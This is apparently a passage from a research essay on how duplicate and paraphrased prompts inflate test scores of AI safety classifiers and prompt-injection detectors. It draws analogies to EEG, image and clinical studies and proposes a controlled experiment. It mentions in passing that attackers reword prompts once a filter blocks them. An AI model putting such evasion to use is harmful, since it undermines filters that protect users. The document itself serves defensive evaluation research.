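When a person looks at the same picture twice, noise makes the two EEG recordings differ. Kaneshiro and colleagues trained a decoder to name the exact photograph, and it was right only 14.46% of the time. A decoder that has learned a picture's label will therefore often fail to recognise the picture from a new recording. An exact copy of a prompt contains no noise, so a classifier that labels a training prompt correctly will normally label the copy correctly too. Inflation per repeated item should therefore be larger than in EEG.

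Almost identical items behave in much the same way. In *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019), Barz and Denzler looked at test images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that had a near-duplicate in the training set. A neural network mislabelled 0% of these images in CIFAR-10 and 2.9% in CIFAR-100, compared with 5.3% and 26.1% of all test images. In the EEG experiment, even the best decoder mislabelled almost half of the responses to familiar pictures.

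Paraphrasing a prompt can change what it asks for, whereas electrical noise in a brain recording does not change what the picture shows. To label paraphrases reliably, a classifier has to learn which changes in wording matter, and learning this also helps it label new requests. Success on a paraphrase therefore depends partly on memory and partly on skill, so paraphrases should inflate a score less than exact copies do.

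### Pretraining and the amount of repetition

Kilgallen and colleagues trained each decoder on 4,356 noisy responses from one person, and it had to learn from these what distinguishes a face from a vegetable. A safety classifier usually starts from a language model that already represents much of a prompt's meaning, so it has less need to memorize individual prompts, which should make inflation smaller. Akhi's fine-tuned classifier fits this expectation, since it caught every new example of two familiar attack types.

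But pretraining does not remove the problem. Larson and Leach used image networks pretrained on ordinary photographs, and near-duplicates still inflated accuracy on five malware benchmarks by 3.7 to 10.5 points. Training on photographs probably prepares a model less well for malware images than training on general text does for prompts, so pretraining may reduce the inflation more in language models.

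The Stanford recordings were also far more repetitive than AdvBench. They had 66 training responses to each familiar picture and only 12 pictures in a class, while AdvBench has about nine versions of each request. A classifier can gain less from memorizing items when there are fewer repeats and more distinct items.

How much a classifier can memorise depends on its size. The main probe in Fomin's study had 4,096 inputs with one weight each, and each round of cross-validation fitted these weights to about 84,000 prompts. Such a probe has little capacity to memorise individual prompts. A guard model with billions of parameters has far more, so results from probes may understate how much repeated prompts inflate guard models' scores.

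### Extending the EEG line to 95%

For an apparent accuracy of 95%, the EEG line predicts an inflation of

−6.19 + 0.26 × 95 = 18.5 points,

which would leave a clean accuracy of 76.5%. But even the best decoder averaged only 51% on familiar pictures, so the experiment has no data near 95%.

The line also fails at the other end of the scale. Guessing between two equally common classes gives 50% accuracy. At that score the line predicts 6.8 points of inflation and a clean accuracy of 43%, which is worse than guessing.

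The answer depends almost entirely on how one adjusts for the different scales. Each row of the table shows the answer if a different quantity from the EEG experiment stays the same for a safety classifier with two equally common classes.

| Quantity that stays the same | Predicted inflation at 95% (points) |
|---|---|
| The fitted line | 18.5 |
| Inflation as a share of accuracy above chance (about 20%) | 9 |
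| Share of errors that repetition removes (about 9%) | 0.5 |

For the last row, the decoders mislabelled 61.5% of responses to unseen pictures on average, and repetition lowered that error rate by 5.4 percentage points, or about 9% of the errors. If repetition also removed 9% of a safety classifier's errors and left an error rate of 5%, the clean error rate would be about 5.5%. All three rules describe the average EEG decoder about equally well, but their predictions for a safety classifier differ by a factor of almost 40.

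The share of repeated prompts, *p*, also sets an upper limit, which a classifier reaches if it remembers every repeat:

inflation = *p*/(1 − *p*) × apparent error rate.

If a classifier's apparent error rate is 5%, repeats inflate its accuracy by at most 0.6 points when they make up a tenth of the prompts, and by at most 5 points when they make up half. An inflation of 18.5 points would require about 79% of the prompts to be repeats. A random split of AdvBench would exceed that share, but most test sets probably would not.

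In the CIFAR results, the benefit of having a near-duplicate in training depended heavily on the network's accuracy on new images. The error rates and the number of copies imply that a near-duplicate raised accuracy on an image by about 5 points in CIFAR-10 and about 25 points in CIFAR-100, where the network did much worse on new images.

### Whether repeats belong in a test set

A decoder meant to show how the brain represents faces or fruit fails if it merely recognises pictures, whereas a filter that recognises a known attack has done part of its job. Familiarity with an attack type can be very useful. In Akhi's test, the released detector ProtectAI v2 caught all 300 obfuscated attacks, while Akhi's own classifier, which had not trained on any such attacks, missed most of them. Akhi attributes the difference to the wider range of attacks in ProtectAI v2's training data.

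Real traffic also contains repeats. *MeanCache* (2024) describes a study of 20 ChatGPT users and more than 27,000 of their queries. On average, 31% of a person's queries closely resembled one they had sent before. *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026) analyses a stream of web searches in which 70% of queries had a paraphrase elsewhere in the stream.

These figures count queries that resemble other queries, not the share of traffic that repeats a classifier's training data. Most of these queries are presumably harmless, and the ChatGPT study left out queries longer than 256 tokens (word fragments), which would exclude many jailbreaks. Similar queries may also need different answers. According to *TweakLLM* (2025), a system can safely reuse a stored answer only when a query almost exactly matches an earlier one or follows a template that many users share.

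Medical researchers have had a similar argument about repeated patients. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, proposed testing diagnostic models only on patients who were not in the training data. Otherwise a model can recognise a patient and repeat the diagnosis from training. For example, they later wrote that in a small enough study, a model could diagnose Parkinson's disease from the length of people's noses.

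Two of the paper's reviewers published their views alongside a reply from Saeb and colleagues, in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017). Max Little objected to a general rule of holding out whole patients because, if patients differ greatly, this can remove a pattern that the model needs and make the score too low. The rule also doesn't prevent other errors, such as those that arise when all the healthy people in a study are younger than the patients. Little suggested trying both kinds of split and looking for the cause of any difference.

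Gaël Varoquaux argued that the way a model is tested should depend on its intended use. A model that will diagnose new patients should be tested on new patients, while one that will follow a known patient over time should be trained on that patient's past measurements and tested on later ones. Saeb and colleagues agreed, and added that a random split is wrong for tracking a known patient too, because it lets the model train on measurements taken after the ones it is tested on.

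Allamanis applies the same principle to computer code. A test of code completion should exclude duplicates, because programmers paste copied code instead of typing it, but a test of a tool that makes obfuscated programs readable should include them if those programs contain copied libraries.

As with refusal benchmarks, whether repeated prompts belong in a safety classifier's test set depends on what the developer claims. If the developer claims that the filter catches new harmful requests, the test should contain only requests with no version in the training data. If the claim is about accuracy on expected traffic, the test should include repeats in the same proportion as that traffic does.

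A random split is unlikely to get this proportion right. Larson and Leach trained a classifier on older malware and tested it on malware that appeared later. In the later malware, 2.3% of images had a near-duplicate in training, against about 18% in comparable random splits. Accuracy was 21% on the later malware and 45% with random splits, although part of that difference may come from changes in the malware. *When Simple Model Just Works* (2025) reports that duplicates arise naturally in internet traffic and make random-split tests trivial, and lists splitting by time as one remedy.

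Suppose a share *p* of test prompts and a share *q* of real traffic repeat training prompts. If *M* is the accuracy on repeats and *G* the accuracy on everything else, the test overestimates accuracy in use by

(*p* − *q*) × (*M* − *G*).

If *M* is 99%, *G* is 80%, and repeats make up half the test prompts but a tenth of the traffic, the classifier scores 89.5% on the test and 81.9% in use. On a test without repeats it scores 80%, which is 1.9 points too low. If developers report *M* and *G* separately, each user can apply their own estimate of *q*. Past traffic may be a poor guide to *q*, because attackers can reword a prompt once a filter blocks it.

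### Where one request ends and another begins

The Stanford experiment used 72 photographs, so it was clear which recordings came from the same one. Prompts have no equally clear unit. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) describes classifiers that judge chat models' answers, trained on data in which each of 16 models had answered every question. The researchers kept all answers to a question on the same side of the split. This keeps identical questions together, but a reworded question counts as new and may fall on the other side.

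Grouping by similarity catches more repeats but makes the result depend on a threshold. When Larson and Leach loosened their threshold for near-duplicates on one malware benchmark, the measured drop in accuracy rose from 3.67 points to 7.34. If the groups are too narrow, versions of a training request remain in the supposedly clean test, so the measured inflation is too small. If they are too broad, the clean test leaves out whole topics, so the measured inflation also includes the difficulty of new topics.

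Different prompts can come from the same source, which adds a second level of grouping, and EEG data can have one too. Kilgallen and colleagues point out that the THINGS-EEG dataset has 12 different pictures of each of 1,854 concepts, so a decoder might learn the concepts even if no picture appears on both sides of a split. With prompts, however, the source often predicts the label, and an experiment has to separate the effect of source from the effect of repeated requests.

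### An experiment for prompts

Researchers could adapt the paired EEG test, which scores one trained decoder on both familiar and unseen pictures, as follows:

1. Collect prompts from several sources and sort them into clusters, each containing different versions of one request with the same label.
2. Take the clusters with at least two prompts. Within each source and label, randomly make half of them familiar and half unseen. Keep matched pairs with opposite labels in the same half.
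3. Set aside one prompt from every cluster for testing.
4. Train a classifier on the remaining prompts from the familiar clusters, and use nothing from the unseen ones.
5. Score the classifier on the test prompts from both halves.
6. Swap the halves, retrain and score again.

The difference between the two scores is the inflation for a test made up entirely of repeats. Because of the swap, every request counts once as familiar and once as unseen, so neither test has easier requests overall. As in the EEG test, scoring one trained classifier twice limits the effect of luck in training. That effect can be large. The accuracy of Akhi's classifier had a standard deviation of 3.3 points over three runs with the same settings. Researchers should choose settings on separate clusters.

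*The Model's Tell* is a partial precedent. It reports tests of a leak detector on all four combinations of familiar and new content with familiar and new attack templates, but the new content came from different collections, so item and source changed together. In the proposed experiment, both halves come from the same sources. A further test on a source absent from training would measure the effect of source identity separately.

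Researchers could check whether a classifier can memorise clusters by repeating the experiment with one random label per cluster and equal numbers of each label within every source. The score on unseen clusters should stay near 50% even if the clusters are too narrow, because each related cluster would have its own random label. They could test for related items placed in different clusters by assigning the random labels to broader groups while still splitting the data by the narrower clusters. A score above 50% on unseen clusters would then show that the classifier recognises related items from the training data.

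Researchers can vary the share of repeats in the test without retraining, since inflation is that share multiplied by the difference between the two scores. They would have to retrain to vary the number of versions of each request in the training set, for example using one, three and nine. They could add unrelated prompts to keep the training set the same size.

### Results that would show each slope

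To estimate the inflation slope, researchers would need classifiers of very different strength, such as word-count models, a nearest-neighbour method, activation probes and fine-tuned language models of several sizes. The table shows three possible outcomes for a weak and a strong classifier.

| Slope | Weak classifier, familiar / unseen (%) | Strong classifier, familiar / unseen (%) | Change in inflation (points) | Slope per point of apparent accuracy |
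|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72 / 70 | 95 / 90 | 2 to 5 | +0.13 |
| Zero | 74 / 70 | 94 / 90 | 4 to 4 | 0 |
| Negative | 78 / 70 | 92 / 90 | 8 to 2 | −0.43 |

A positive slope would mean that stronger classifiers gain more from repeats, as in the comparison between EEG decoders. A negative slope would mean that they gain less, as they must if every classifier remembers all its training prompts. Inflation could also rise with accuracy at first and fall near the ceiling. A straight line fitted to such data might have a slope of zero even though inflation varied greatly, so researchers should also plot the individual classifiers.

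They should also measure accuracy on one half of the test clusters and inflation on the other. Chance errors in the accuracy scores would then no longer affect the inflation figures, which would remove the main source of a false slope in such regressions.

### How many prompts it would take

The table gives the approximate number of clusters needed for an 80% chance of detecting 2 points of inflation at the usual 5% significance level. It assumes one test prompt per cluster and no swap.

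| Accuracy on unseen clusters | Accuracy on familiar clusters | Clusters in each test |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 82% | 6,000 |
| 90% | 92% | 3,200 |
| 95% | 97% | 1,500 |

Swapping the halves can greatly reduce the number of clusters needed, because it compares each prompt with itself. If the classifier with 80% accuracy labels one prompt in ten correctly in one run and wrongly in the other, about 2,000 clusters in total would be enough, instead of 12,000.

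Using several test prompts from each cluster would add little information and could distort the score. In *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors* (2022), large groups of duplicates in the test set raised a detector's score noticeably when it classified them correctly and lowered it when the detector misclassified them.

Existing collections may not have enough suitable clusters. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026), a study of a system for blocking prompt injections, sorted 25,000 prompts into 21,807 groups of near-copies, so at most 3,193 groups can contain more than one prompt. Researchers would probably have to write or generate paraphrases, using the same method for both halves so that style does not distinguish familiar clusters from unfamiliar ones.

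Estimating the slope also requires enough classifiers. With 20 spread evenly between 75% and 95% clean accuracy, and inflation scattered by about 1 point around the line, researchers could detect a slope of about 0.1 in either direction, or a 2-point change in inflation from the least accurate classifier to the most accurate. The classifiers' errors would not be independent, because they would all share the same test prompts. To account for this, researchers could calculate the confidence interval by repeatedly resampling whole clusters and refitting the line.
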